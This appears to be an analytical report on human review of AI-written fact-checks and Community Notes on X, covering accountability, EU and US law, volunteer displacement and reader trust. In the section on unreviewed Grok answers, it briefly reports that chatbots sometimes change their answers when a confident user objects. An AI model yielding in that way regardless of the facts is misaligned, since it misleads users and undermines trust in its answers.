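| Who or what chooses the 180 notes | Wrong notes | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 18 | 10% |
| The software's own score | 9 | 5% |
| Volunteers | 5 | 2.8% |

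The volunteers prevent 13 more wrong notes than random selection would, and four more than software that could do the job without them. The second figure is the better measure of what people add, because a company that ended human review would probably not start publishing notes at random. The volunteers in this example also hold back 725 accurate notes, and the experts' judgements would show how many of those notes readers needed.

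If volunteers had published 18 wrong notes, their choices would have been no more accurate than chance. The Helpful rate would still have been 18%, about the same as R Street found for AI notes. A Helpful rate therefore can't show whether review removes errors.

A real study would need more than 180 published notes, because a difference between five and nine wrong notes could easily be luck. It could include extra published notes and adjust for this in the analysis. The cost seems manageable. R Street's middle estimate for fact-checking one note is an hour of work at $55.11, so having two experts check 1,000 notes would cost about $110,000, before paying anyone to settle disagreements.

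The same design would work for review that changes a label. In a newsroom, experts could score the machine's draft and the editor's final version without knowing which was which. For Collaborative Notes, they could score the first and last versions to see whether notes become more accurate as their helpfulness scores rise.

Testing the same drafts would still miss how human review changes the drafts themselves, since volunteers' ratings affect AI writers' quotas and training. Researchers could estimate part of this effect by giving the same posts to two versions of a model, only one of them trained on volunteers' ratings, and having experts check both sets of drafts.

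## Who answers for a published label

Reviewers will miss some wrong labels however careful they are, and anyone harmed by one needs to know whom to ask about it. Whether someone is accountable for a label depends on the answers to five questions. Is an identifiable party responsible for it? Can that party give reasons for it? Can people contest it? Will someone correct it if it is wrong? And does anyone bear a consequence for the error?

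The AI note that wrongly dated MSNBC's video of a Boston protest to 2017 is a good test case because the mistake is simple. Volunteers never approved the note, but screenshots of it led to public accusations that MSNBC had manipulated its coverage, according to CJR.

The same wrong label could reach the public through a newsroom editor who signs off an AI draft, volunteers who vote for an AI note, or a chatbot that answers a user's question without anyone checking the answer.

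| | Newsroom | Volunteer vote | Unreviewed AI answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible? | The publisher and its editor | The AI writer's operator, often under an alias | The company that runs the chatbot |
| Can they give reasons? | Yes, with sources | The ratings are public, but no rater has to explain | The chatbot can produce some, perhaps not the real ones |
| Can people contest it? | Yes, with the newsroom and then IFCN | Yes, by asking for more ratings | Only informally, by replying |
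| Will someone correct it? | IFCN's code requires it | Only if ratings change or the writer withdraws it | Perhaps, in a new reply |
| Does anyone bear a consequence? | Loss of reputation or IFCN status, or a lawsuit | A smaller quota, if raters object | Loss of reputation, or a lawsuit |

Responsibility is clearest in the newsroom, at least on paper. More surprisingly, it is clearer for the chatbot's answer than for the note that volunteers approved.

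### A newsroom that signs off an AI draft

Fact-checkers' main professional rules are in IFCN's *The commitments of the Code of Principles*. Independent assessors judge each applicant against 31 criteria, and an advisory board reviews the assessments. The criteria make no exception for text drafted by AI, so an organisation that publishes an AI's mistake has the same duties as if a reporter had made it.

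A signatory's website has to explain who exercises editorial control and how, and give readers an easy way to contact the editorial team, so MSNBC would know where to complain. The newsroom would also have to identify its significant evidence in enough detail for readers to repeat the check. If the newsroom had based the date on a 2017 video of a different crowd, MSNBC could open that video and point out the difference.

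Other criteria might have prevented the mistake. Signatories must check the key elements of a claim against more than one named source, unless only one is relevant, and must contact the person who made the claim where possible. A phone call to MSNBC would probably have established the date before publication.

Once MSNBC had produced credible evidence, the newsroom would have to correct the label openly and try to get the correction to people who had seen the original. If the newsroom refused, MSNBC could complain to the IFCN. Signatories have to tell their readers about that option.

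The code is weakest on enforcement. It binds only organisations that choose to sign it, and IFCN cannot fine them or award damages. IFCN can revoke their certification, which matters most to organisations that want to work for Meta, because Meta requires its fact-checking partners to be certified. That threat is presumably weaker in the United States now that Meta has ended its programme there.

A correction also has to reach every copy of the label. If Meta's software had applied the label to 180 matching posts, the newsroom could correct its own article in minutes but would depend on Meta to update the labels on those posts.

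### A volunteer vote on an AI note

X publishes the code of its bridging algorithm and the ratings it uses, which let outside researchers refit the algorithm to 133 million ratings. Miller and colleagues have also released the code of the Community Writer, including its prompts. Few newsrooms disclose this much. A newspaper's readers cannot download the drafts an editor rejected or find out how close a decision was.

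If the Boston note had become Helpful, an outsider could have worked out how it got that status. X releases data on notes' statuses after 48 hours. The outsider could then have seen how each pseudonymous account rated the note and which reasons it ticked, and run the formula to check that X followed its own rules. This is a strong safeguard against a company secretly overruling the vote.

It is a much weaker safeguard against a mistaken vote. The data would show why the note passed, but only the raters could explain why they believed the video was from 2017, and they are not required to do so.

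It may also be true that no single rater made the difference. For example, a wrong note might have ten ratings from each side, eight of them "helpful". With the simplified numbers from the earlier example of the bridging formula, its score is about 0.50. If any one of its 16 supporters had not rated it, the score would be about 0.49, still well above the 0.40 needed for publication. Each supporter could therefore truthfully say that the note would have appeared anyway.

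MSNBC could ask for another review of the note, which would bring in more raters who would not have to explain their ratings either. The AI writer could also post a correction, as the real one eventually did when it shared a screenshot of its note and said that the video was from 2025. That was more than many human contributors would do, but no rule required it, and the correction would not automatically reach someone who had seen only a screenshot of the original note.

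The penalties also apply to factual errors only when enough raters recognise them. A writer's quota can shrink if volunteers reject its notes. But if they approve a wrong note and never notice the mistake, the note improves the writer's hit rate and may earn it a larger quota. A rater who correctly objected could lose influence for disagreeing with the outcome.

### Who runs the AI writers

X shows contributors under aliases. The top contributor in the ranking Mantzarlis published in November 2025 was "zesty walnut grackle", the AI writer behind the Boston note. Aliases protect volunteers from harassment by people whose posts they correct. There is less reason to hide who operates a program that submits hundreds of notes, especially if the operator is a company.

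AI writers' share of notes has grown substantially since then. In November 2025, CJR found eight accounts writing between 5% and 10% of publicly visible notes each day. AI writers' share of Helpful notes averaged 11% in December and reached about 18% in early January, according to Indicator's *Grok, is this true*. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes.

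Indicator, which calculated the May figure, described the people with this power as "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". But in September, Miller and colleagues reported that X's own team uses several accounts to run the Community Writer, the source of about half of June's Helpful notes. In October, DiResta wrote that X runs the six AI writers that dominate the programme.

Neither source gives the number of X's accounts that were among the eight Indicator counted in May. The overlap must be large, unless the ranking changed almost completely in a few weeks. Anyone can check, because the Community Writer's public code includes a list of its accounts.

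The team says it uses several accounts to test experimental features without disrupting the main system. Having several accounts also allows it to submit more notes. In June, the Community Writer submitted notes or revisions on about 1,430 posts a day. X allows a writer at most 500 notes a day, so if that limit applies to each account, the Community Writer needed at least three accounts.

X responds to worries about concentration by saying that users, "not the platform or an AI", control which notes appear. X's Keith Coleman also told Indicator that people clearly value AI notes, citing the growing number on X. The Community Writer has to follow the same rules as its competitors.

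X is right that no AI note appears without enough support from volunteers, which anyone can check in the data. But this only addresses who approves a note. X's team chooses the models, writes their instructions and sets the filters that discard most posts before volunteers can vote. It also wrote the rules for counting the votes. X is still responsible for the notes, as a newspaper would be for its own staff's articles even if readers voted on which to print.

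Mahadevan and DiResta both run their AI writers under their own names. X could require the operator of any high-volume AI writer to provide a name and a contact address that people could use to report mistakes. CJR notes that X currently cannot see how outside developers built their AI writers.

### An answer that nobody reviewed

Suppose someone had asked Grok under MSNBC's video whether the footage was old, and Grok had publicly replied that it was from 2017. Users would not have voted on the answer, so the company that runs Grok could not say they had chosen it. On the first test, this is the simplest of the three arrangements.

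The others are harder to pass. MSNBC could ask Grok to explain its answer, but the explanation, though fluent, might not reflect how the model reached that answer. If MSNBC objected, Grok might change its answer, but it might also have done so if MSNBC had been wrong, since chatbots sometimes change their answers when a confident user objects. A new reply would not necessarily reach people who had read the first one, and other people asking the same question could still get the wrong date.

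Answers from Grok may be replacing some reviewed labels. Indicator reports that a paper by Renault and colleagues found a substantial fall in proposed notes after Grok was introduced. The researchers could not show that Grok caused the fall, but they suspected that people were using chatbots instead of notes. Questions to Grok can also help produce reviewed notes, because X uses them to find posts for AI note writers.

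### Reviewers who take the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, gives a reason to doubt that a human reviewer makes a label more accountable. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator can end up absorbing the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

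One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which early accounts largely blamed on the operators. A light on their control panel had suggested that a valve was closed when it was stuck open. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. A reviewer who sees that a note has passed X's link test could similarly assume that the linked page supports the note, when the test shows only that the page loads.

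Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 such policies and found that people are often unable to provide the oversight expected of them, partly because they rely too much on the algorithms. The policies can then make a faulty system look safe and shift responsibility from the agencies and companies that chose it to the people who operate it.

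An editor who receives 82 AI fact-checks each morning, as many as Caulfield's agent handled overnight, has about five minutes for each in a seven-hour day. If a wrong date gets through, the record will include the editor's approval but may not include who decided that one person could review 82 checks in a day.

On X, raters are unlikely to lose their jobs over a bad note, and nobody would know whom to blame. When X says that users decide what appears, it assigns responsibility to a group that nobody can question or penalise. Elish worried that individuals would be blamed unfairly, but on X the more likely problem is that nobody takes the blame.

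This argument applies to nominal review, in which people have responsibility without the power to do the job. But an editor who can reject a draft, delay it or stop the whole batch has real control, so it is reasonable to hold that editor partly responsible. The publisher should bear the main legal responsibility because it decides how many drafts to produce and how much time to allow for each. Removing the editor would leave those choices unchanged and take away a chance to catch mistakes.

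This answer is convincing only if an organisation can show that its reviewers have such power. It could publish how many drafts the reviewers reject and how long they spend on each, or plant a few known errors and count how many they find. Green similarly argues that public agencies should have to justify using an algorithm, and show evidence that the planned oversight works, before they adopt the algorithm.

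### The European disclosure rule

Under Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act, an organisation that uses AI to write text informing the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. The organisation is exempt if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The rule has applied since 2 August 2026.

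The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July, set a fairly high standard for what counts as review. Reviewers must have relevant knowledge and professional judgement, examine the substance of the text deliberately, and at least check the facts. Correcting the grammar doesn't qualify, and neither does a quick approval by an editor who hasn't engaged with the content.

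Under the guidelines, the exemption no longer applies if a chatbot changes the substance of a label after an editor approves it. A newsroom that lets software shorten "substantially misleading" to "false" after sign-off would need to have a person review the text again or disclose the use of AI.

A person or company must also hold what the guidelines call the ultimate legal responsibility for publication, and should be easy to identify and contact. Because a company can hold this responsibility, the law does not require an individual editor to take the blame. Employees who use AI under their employer's instructions are not separately responsible for the disclosure either. In these respects, the Act partly addresses Elish's concern.

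The outcome for the Boston label would differ across the three arrangements. A newsroom that had properly checked the AI's draft could publish it without mentioning AI, despite the wrong date, because the exemption depends on the review and not on its result. A newsroom whose editor had approved the draft without reading it would have to disclose the AI.

A volunteer vote on X would probably not qualify for the exemption. Some raters have relevant knowledge and check the facts, but nobody ensures that raters do so. Nobody clearly holds editorial responsibility either. X could claim it, but that would be hard to reconcile with its position that users, not the platform, control what appears.

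Without the exemption, the "deployer" of the AI writer must disclose that AI wrote the note. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. A platform that only passes on other people's AI text is not a deployer, and neither is someone using AI for personal, non-professional reasons. The rule may therefore not cover a hobbyist's AI writer, but X is probably a deployer of the Community Writer. X's location in the United States makes no difference, because it knows that people in the EU will see the notes.

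X's purple text for AI notes appears on the rating form and on each note's details page. Under the guidelines, people must be able to notice the disclosure easily when they first see AI-written text, and information hidden under layers of menus is not enough. If readers have to open the details page to learn that AI wrote a note, X may not be complying.

An unreviewed reply from Grok would also need a disclosure if it counts as published text, which seems likely when anyone on X can read it. The guidelines exclude a chatbot's news summary only when it is visible just to the person who asked for it. An account that is plainly a chatbot may already meet the disclosure requirement.

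The maximum fine is the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or the lower of the two for small and medium-sized companies. A fact-checking organisation with a turnover of €500,000 would risk at most €15,000. Anyone can complain to the national authority that enforces the rule. However, the fine is for failing to disclose the use of AI, so MSNBC could not use this rule to have the date corrected.

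These guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Organisations can also sign a voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026), signatories promise to have policies for human review before publication, and media companies can rely on their existing editorial procedures. This saves newsrooms some paperwork but makes it important that those procedures catch an AI's mistakes.

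Under the exemption, readers cannot tell a careful check from a careless one, because the article does not mention AI in either case. A newsroom could avoid this problem by disclosing its use of AI anyway and saying what its editor checked.

### Complaints about labels in Europe

The Digital Services Act is the EU's main law on online platforms. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain, free of charge, if a platform removes their post, restricts its visibility or suspends their account because it considers the content illegal or against its terms. The platform cannot use software alone to decide the complaint. Article 21 lets users take the dispute to a certified outside body, whose decisions are not binding.

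Whether this covers a label depends mainly on what else happens to the post. When Meta reduces the distribution of a post that a fact-checker has rated false, it restricts the post's visibility, so the poster has a good argument that they have the right to complain. A Community Note usually leaves the post where it is and adds text below it, which makes the argument harder, even though a note can embarrass the poster just as much.

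Ordinary notes on X are probably outside the complaint rules in Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, though the wording leaves some room for disagreement. Article 20 applies only when a platform acts because a post is illegal or breaks its terms, and a note saying that a video is old doesn't claim either. X could also argue that volunteers, not the company, made the decision. However, the European Commission's public database of moderation decisions includes labelling among the visibility restrictions that platforms can report, which suggests that a label alone can sometimes count as a restriction.

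MSNBC would have another option, because notes are also content. If it believed the note was defamatory under the law of an EU country, it could report the note as illegal under Article 16. X would then have to decide on the report, and MSNBC could challenge that decision under Article 20. This works only for illegal content, and a note that gives the wrong date for a flood without harming anyone's reputation might be lawful.

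Regulators can also examine the whole system instead of a single note. The largest platforms must assess and reduce risks to public debate, and in December 2023 the Commission opened an investigation of X that included the effectiveness of Community Notes. The investigation could change how X runs the programme, but it does not give an individual poster a ruling on whether their label was fair.

### Labels in American courts

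People who have sued over fact-checkers' labels in the United States have mostly lost. The television journalist John Stossel sued Facebook's owner and a fact-checking organisation for defamation over the labels "missing context" and "partly false" on videos about climate change. A federal court in California dismissed the case in October 2022. It treated the labels as opinions and reasoned that calling something a fact-check does not turn the assessment into a statement of objective fact.

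The political commentator Candace Owens sued the fact-checking site Lead Stories and the publisher of *USA Today* over fact-checks of posts about COVID-19. She said the fact-checks had cost her advertising income on Facebook. A Delaware court dismissed the case in 2021, and the state's supreme court upheld the dismissal in 2022. In 2024 a federal appeals court also rejected a lawsuit against Meta by Children's Health Defense, a group that campaigns against vaccines. The group had argued, among other things, that Meta's labels and restrictions violated its right to free speech. The court found that Meta had acted as a private company, not as part of the government.

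The Boston note would be easier to challenge than the labels in Stossel's case, because whether a video was filmed in 2017 is a question of fact, while whether context is missing is partly a matter of judgement. Telling viewers that a news channel has presented old footage as new could also damage the channel's reputation.

MSNBC would first have to find someone to sue. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms and their users from liability for content that someone else provided. If an outside developer's AI writer had produced the note, Section 230 would very likely protect X. The developer would be a more realistic defendant, though MSNBC might need a court order to learn who was behind the alias. The raters would have a strong defence because they did not write the note.

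The protection does not extend to content that a company creates itself, even in part. X's team built the Community Writer and chose its instructions, so a court could well treat X as a creator of its notes. X might answer that the model relied on other people's sources and that volunteers approved the notes, but any author finds sources, and a vote to publish a note does not change who wrote it. The same reasoning applies to Grok's replies. Neither point is settled law, but by writing half of the visible notes itself, X may have exposed itself to lawsuits that it could avoid while volunteers wrote them.

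Even then, MSNBC would have to prove fault. As a well-known news channel, it would probably count as a public figure, so it would need to show that the defendant knew the date was false or had serious doubts about it. That is hard to prove when a model wrote the sentence and nobody at the company had read it.

A case against OpenAI illustrates the difficulty. ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement, and Walters sued. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company had warned users about errors and the journalist had not believed the answer. The court also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered damages.

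A published label would make some of those defences weaker. It appears publicly under a post, and X presents Helpful notes as ones that people with different views have endorsed, so readers have more reason to believe them. In a newsroom, an editor also reviews the label, and a court can examine what that editor knew. If records showed that the editor had opened a page with the correct date and approved "2017" anyway, MSNBC would have a much better case than against a company whose staff had never seen the draft.

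Companies could therefore have an incentive to publish AI text without reviewing it. Detailed review records make it easier to prove that a publisher ignored a warning, while a publisher that never read the text may find it easier to say that it did not know of a problem. Courts could reduce this advantage by treating the publication of unchecked factual accusations as reckless in itself, but under American law a failure to investigate is generally not enough to show recklessness when the person accused is a public figure.

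## What power reviewers, authors and readers keep

A person can be accountable for a label without having much say in it. Agency means having real power over which claims get checked, what goes in the label, whether it appears, and whether to take on the task at all. A volunteer on X who used to write notes and now only rates them has lost some, but not all, of this power.

| | What gets checked | What the label says | Whether it appears | Opting out |
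|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsroom fact-checker | Proposes claims to an editor | Writes or edits it | Advises the editor | Can object, as an employee |
| Crowd worker | No say | Picks from fixed answers | No say | Can leave, usually unpaid |
| Volunteer on X | Can write about any post | Only in their own notes | One vote among many | Free to stop |
| Author of the post | No say | No say | Can ask for another review | Can delete the post |
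| Reader | Can request a note | No say | No say, unless they join as a rater | Can ignore the label |

### Fact-checkers and the finished draft

Professionals have the most power over a label, and they want to keep that power. Noain-Sánchez, Rodríguez-Fernández and Santín-Durán (2026), in *Implicaciones éticas del uso de IA en verificación*, interviewed 11 fact-checkers and five academics in Spain in the first half of 2025. They found that AI helped mainly with monitoring before a check and distributing the result afterwards. During the check, AI had little autonomy and automated systems were unreliable. They concluded that AI should complement professional judgement rather than replace it.

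Most Spanish fact-checkers had no published rules for AI. The exception was Newtral, which said in a short 2024 guide that AI should make each journalist more efficient, not replace journalists with machines. Newtral also promised to build its own algorithms instead of relying on opaque ones from other companies, which gives its staff some control over their tools. Few small organisations could afford to build their own.

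A newsroom could keep a promise not to replace people and still change what its journalists do all day. If an agent like Caulfield's delivers 82 finished checks each morning, a journalist who used to choose claims, look for evidence and argue about verdicts becomes something like a proofreader. The journalist can still overturn any verdict, but needs time to recheck the evidence and a reason to suspect a mistake.

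Spotting what a draft has missed also takes skill. Someone who has spent years tracing photos may be more likely to notice that an agent never looked at the games on a shop shelf than someone who has only approved finished checks. In Google DeepMind's experiments, unaided participants became more accurate in later rounds, which suggests that people get better at judging claims with practice, though the more accurate participants may also have been more likely to return.

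The interviews can't show whether fact-checkers lose this skill when they use AI. A newsroom could find out by having each fact-checker do a few checks a month without AI and recording the errors and the time taken. This would also keep them in practice.

### Crowd workers and fixed questions

Paid crowd workers have much less power, because someone else chooses the claim, the question and the possible answers. In *Understanding the Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge health headlines, half true and half false. Participants had to call each headline true or false, then rate their confidence and their willingness to share it.

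The researchers acknowledged that real news can be partly true, and they chose short headlines that anyone could verify as true or false. That is reasonable for an experiment, but a choice between true and false would work badly for the television claim about unvaccinated hospital patients, because workers could not answer "substantially misleading". A seven-point scale would help, but it still wouldn't record the reason for a rating.

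Paying per judgement can also discourage careful work. At 50p per judgement, a worker who takes two minutes on each earns £15 an hour, while one who opens the sources and takes five minutes earns £6. On Mechanical Turk, whoever sets the task can reject finished work and not pay for it.

Accuracy bonuses, like the one DeepMind's team offered, don't fully solve this, because they reward agreement with the reference verdict. A worker who correctly disagrees with a bad reference verdict is less likely to get the bonus. This is a risk because even senior experts' verdicts can be questionable, as in *NewsBench*.

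Workers can refuse a task by leaving it, but then they usually earn nothing. A better task would let them say that the question is unclear, explain why, and still receive full pay. This would cost little and help researchers find bad questions. Warren and colleagues offered something close to this by letting participants ask for more research instead of accepting the model's verdict.

### From writing notes to rating them

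Volunteers on X can still write a note about any post, but an AI note is often there first. Miller and colleagues found that in June 2026, on posts where the Community Writer and someone else both proposed a note, the Community Writer's came first 60% of the time, excluding deleted notes. A volunteer who arrives later can rate that note or write a competing one, which needs its own ratings.

Someone who writes a note chooses the post, the source and the wording, though the note will probably never appear. A rater gets one vote on someone else's text, and that vote seldom changes the result. Together, raters can block a bad note, as they did with the mistaken AI notes that Columbia Journalism Review found. But they can't approve a note that nobody has proposed, and the Community Writer can delete a note before most raters see it.

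Rating also takes a lot of time. The R Street Institute estimated that volunteers spent 43,100 hours rating AI notes in seven months, assuming a minute and a half per rating.

Collaborative Notes are meant to give volunteers more influence over the wording. De and colleagues argue that suggesting a change is easier than writing a note from scratch, so more people may take part. That is plausible, but most people who gave feedback had already earned the right to write notes, and Grok decides which suggestions to use.

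A few people, such as Renée DiResta, have gained power over both the subject and the wording of notes by running their own AI writers. This takes technical skill and sometimes money. DiResta says in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that searching posts on X with the bot required paying for access or for Grok. When Miller and colleagues counted the AI accounts that had shown notes to volunteers, only 19 were still active, including X's own.

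X also gives its small group of top writers more influence than other volunteers have. Top writers can see users' requests for notes, and their notes get priority when X notifies people about notes to rate.

### Are AI writers displacing people?

The number of people writing notes was falling before AI notes were common. Indicator (2025) found 26% fewer notes and 8.4% fewer monthly authors in the first ten months of 2025 than in the same months of 2024. X accepted its first AI writer only in September 2025, so AI notes can explain little of the decline. The number of people writing notes in Japanese, however, rose by 8%.

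New writers had also been leaving sooner. Of those who wrote their first note in the first half of 2023, 63% were still contributing six months later, compared with 44% of those who started in the second half of 2024, according to Indicator.

People may stop writing notes because X doesn't publish the ones they write. In *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025) tested this by comparing people whose first note scored just above the 0.40 publication threshold with people whose first note scored just below it. These notes should be about equally good, so a difference in what the writers did next would probably come from publication.

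They estimated that publication made people 9.6 percentage points more likely to write a second note, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 3.3 points to a rise of 23.5, so the true effect could be zero. An earlier version of the analysis had found a 5% increase and treated it as support for the idea. They also found that when no notes were visible on X for a short period in May 2025, the number of contributors fell to 57% of its usual level. Many people therefore kept contributing, though some may not have noticed the outage.

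AI writers could indirectly discourage people from writing notes by taking ratings that human notes would otherwise have received. The evidence so far doesn't show whether people would stop writing if their notes went unpublished.

R Street found that people wrote a fairly steady 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month between September 2025 and March 2026, while AI writers' output rose from 93 notes in the first month to 8,109 in February. It concluded that AI was adding notes without displacing human writers. The figures fit that conclusion, but even in March AI writers produced only 12.7% of notes, and the comparison includes no month from before they joined. The number of human writers could also have fallen while their note count held steady, if those who stayed wrote more.

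People don't seem to have written far fewer notes after that. The Community Writer submitted notes on about 40,000 posts in four weeks of June, and these made up 41% of all proposed notes. That leaves roughly 58,000 from everyone else, or about 62,000 in a 30-day month. Some of those came from other AI writers, but the human total was probably close to R Street's range.

People seem to be getting fewer notes published. Between the start of September 2025 and September 2026, the daily number of Helpful notes from all writers rose by 86%, so for every 100 before AI writers joined, there were later 186. If the Community Writer still wrote 52% of them, as it did in June, everyone else wrote about 89. Those 89 include notes by other AI writers, so the number written by people would have fallen by at least 11%.

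AI writers may have caused this drop by attracting ratings, or the earlier decline may have continued. In November 2025, people held nine of the top ten places in Mantzarlis's ranking of accounts by number of Helpful notes, and the headline said that bots weren't replacing humans "yet". Six months later, eight AI accounts were writing half of all visible notes, and Indicator wrote that bots were replacing humans.

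Of the posts with a Helpful note in June, 42% had no human note. X's team interprets this as a sign that people were content with the AI note, but it could also mean that people who would once have written notes on those posts have left.

X could test this by delaying AI notes for a few hours on a random sample of posts, excluding emergencies. Suppose people wrote notes on 300 of every 1,000 posts with the delay and 200 without it. AI notes would then be replacing human notes on about 100 posts in every 1,000. X's explanation would be convincing if the people who chose not to write notes had also seen the AI note and rated it helpful.

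If the delay made no difference, the missing writers might have left already or might never have existed. Researchers could check by following individual writers over time. R Street found that AI writers largely ignore cryptocurrency scams, so people who write about those scams have faced little competition from AI. If writers on subjects that AI covers heavily have become much more likely to quit since September 2025, and those who write about scams have not, AI is probably driving people away.

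Outsiders could do much of this with X's public data, which identify each writer by a pseudonym. They can't easily ask former writers why they left, because contributors are anonymous, but X could survey them.

### The authors of labelled posts

Someone whose post gets a note can ask for another review but has no other formal say over the note. Miller and colleagues cite one study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and another in which a note raised the odds of the author deleting the post by 103%. If authors would otherwise have deleted 10% of such posts, a note would raise that to about 18%.

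Authors with a large following may be able to influence the vote. Columbia Journalism Review described an account called Shadow of Ezra, which asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote down a note on one of its posts. The note had become Helpful about three hours after the post, and lost that status after about a day. The appeal may not have been the cause, since ordinary ratings also change a note's status. The reporters found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another.

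An author who is telling the truth has no comparable way to get a favourable label. Volunteers can write notes saying a post is not misleading, but X's scoring code never displays them. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about. Volunteers had written 2,981 notes supporting 1,557 of these posts, and readers saw none of those notes. The supporting notes made up more than a quarter of all the notes volunteers wrote on the sample.

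The rule makes sense because a note under every accurate post would be tedious. But it also means that when hundreds of replies call a genuine video fake, readers can't get a note confirming that it's real. A platform could allow such notes only on posts that many users have questioned.

### What readers can ask for

Readers can influence what gets checked by requesting a note, but volunteers have their own priorities. *Request a Note* (2025) analysed 98,685 posts on which users had requested one. Volunteers favoured posts that were more misleading and posts by authors with more exposure to misinformation, but neglected the political posts that requesters cared about. This may be a sensible use of volunteers' time, since political notes are rarely published, but it leaves many readers without the check they wanted.

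A chatbot almost always gives readers an answer. Indicator reported an estimate by Renault, Mosleh and Rand that users made almost 1.4 million fact-checking requests on X to Grok and another AI tool, Perplexity, between March and September 2025. In the sample from *Fact-check?*, Grok typically replied within a minute. Only 3.3% of the posts displayed a note, and the typical note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok.

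Readers have more power to get a claim checked than they used to, but usually no person has reviewed the quick answer they get. Chatbots may also be drawing people away from Community Notes, which is slower. Zhou and Hou, whom Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite, found that engagement with Community Notes fell after X introduced its chatbot Grok.

### Which labels readers trust

Readers also decide whether to believe a label, which may depend on who they think made it. For *Journalistic interventions matter*, Jia and Lee (2024) surveyed 1,003 American adults in March 2022, before ChatGPT existed, asking them to rate how effective labels from four sources were on a scale from 1 to 7.

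| Source of the label | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Professional fact-checkers | 4.24 |
| News media | 4.12 |
| Algorithms | 4.02 |
| Other users | 3.88 |

Fact-checkers scored significantly higher than algorithms and users, but the differences were small. The source of the label explained about 1% of the variation in ratings, while party affiliation explained about 6%. Republicans rated every kind of label lower. The survey measured opinions about labels, not whether a label changed anyone's mind. Its "other users" category didn't include notes approved by people with opposing views, which readers might trust more.

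An early experiment found that readers had good reason to be careful with a language model's fact-checks. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), the model correctly identified 90% of false headlines, but its fact-checks did not significantly improve participants' ability to tell true headlines from false ones, while fact-checks by people did. When the model wrongly called a true headline false, participants believed the headline less, and when it was unsure about a false one, they believed it more. Today's models are much better, but a wrong label would still mislead a reader who followed it.

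Later studies found that fact-checks can still work when people are told about AI's role. In three experiments with 3,978 participants, Chae and Tewksbury (2024, *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*) found that fact-checks described as AI-assisted still helped people tell true claims from false ones.

Lu and colleagues showed participants earlier participants' verdicts and one from a supposed health expert, and showed some of them an AI verdict as well. In an exploratory analysis, the AI verdict influenced people's judgements more than the expert's did. Participants were bad at recognising when the AI was wrong, so its mistakes misled them.

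People's stated opinions of AI fact-checks are less favourable. *Fact-Checking Misinformation in the Age of AI* (Zhang, Fang and Pan, 2026), an experiment with 480 participants, found that people thought less of fact-checks by AI alone, but rated a fact-check higher in quality when it was described as a collaboration between a person and AI. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found a similar distrust of AI text in general. Its representative sample of British adults considered a text less accurate when it had an AI label.

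Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When an AI Says It Is False*, offer a likely explanation for some of these mixed results. They showed 291 American adults posts that either an AI or a human fact-checker had supposedly flagged. Overall, participants trusted the two about equally. They assumed AI was objective and accurate but lacked human judgement, and these beliefs offset each other. According to Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons*, participants trusted AI more to spot suspicious wording and humans more to piece together evidence.

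In an experiment repeated in two countries, AI fact-checks worked mostly for progressives (University of Colorado Boulder, 2026). A platform that replaced professional fact-checkers with AI to win over conservatives might therefore fail to do so.

Notes on X mix human and AI work, so the most relevant evidence is on how readers react to a mixture. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) tested this on comments that might contain bad arguments, not on fact-checks. Participants' average trust was 3.69 when the label named a human source, 3.34 for "Human+AI", 2.98 for "AI+Human" and 2.88 for AI alone. Trust was significantly higher for "Human+AI" than for AI alone, but the difference between "AI+Human" and AI alone was not significant. A note that AI writes and volunteers approve seems closer to "AI+Human", so telling readers about the volunteers might not raise trust much.

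These experiments changed what people were told about a text, not how carefully anyone had reviewed it. A publisher could therefore gain trust by adding "reviewed by a person" to labels that an editor approved in five seconds.
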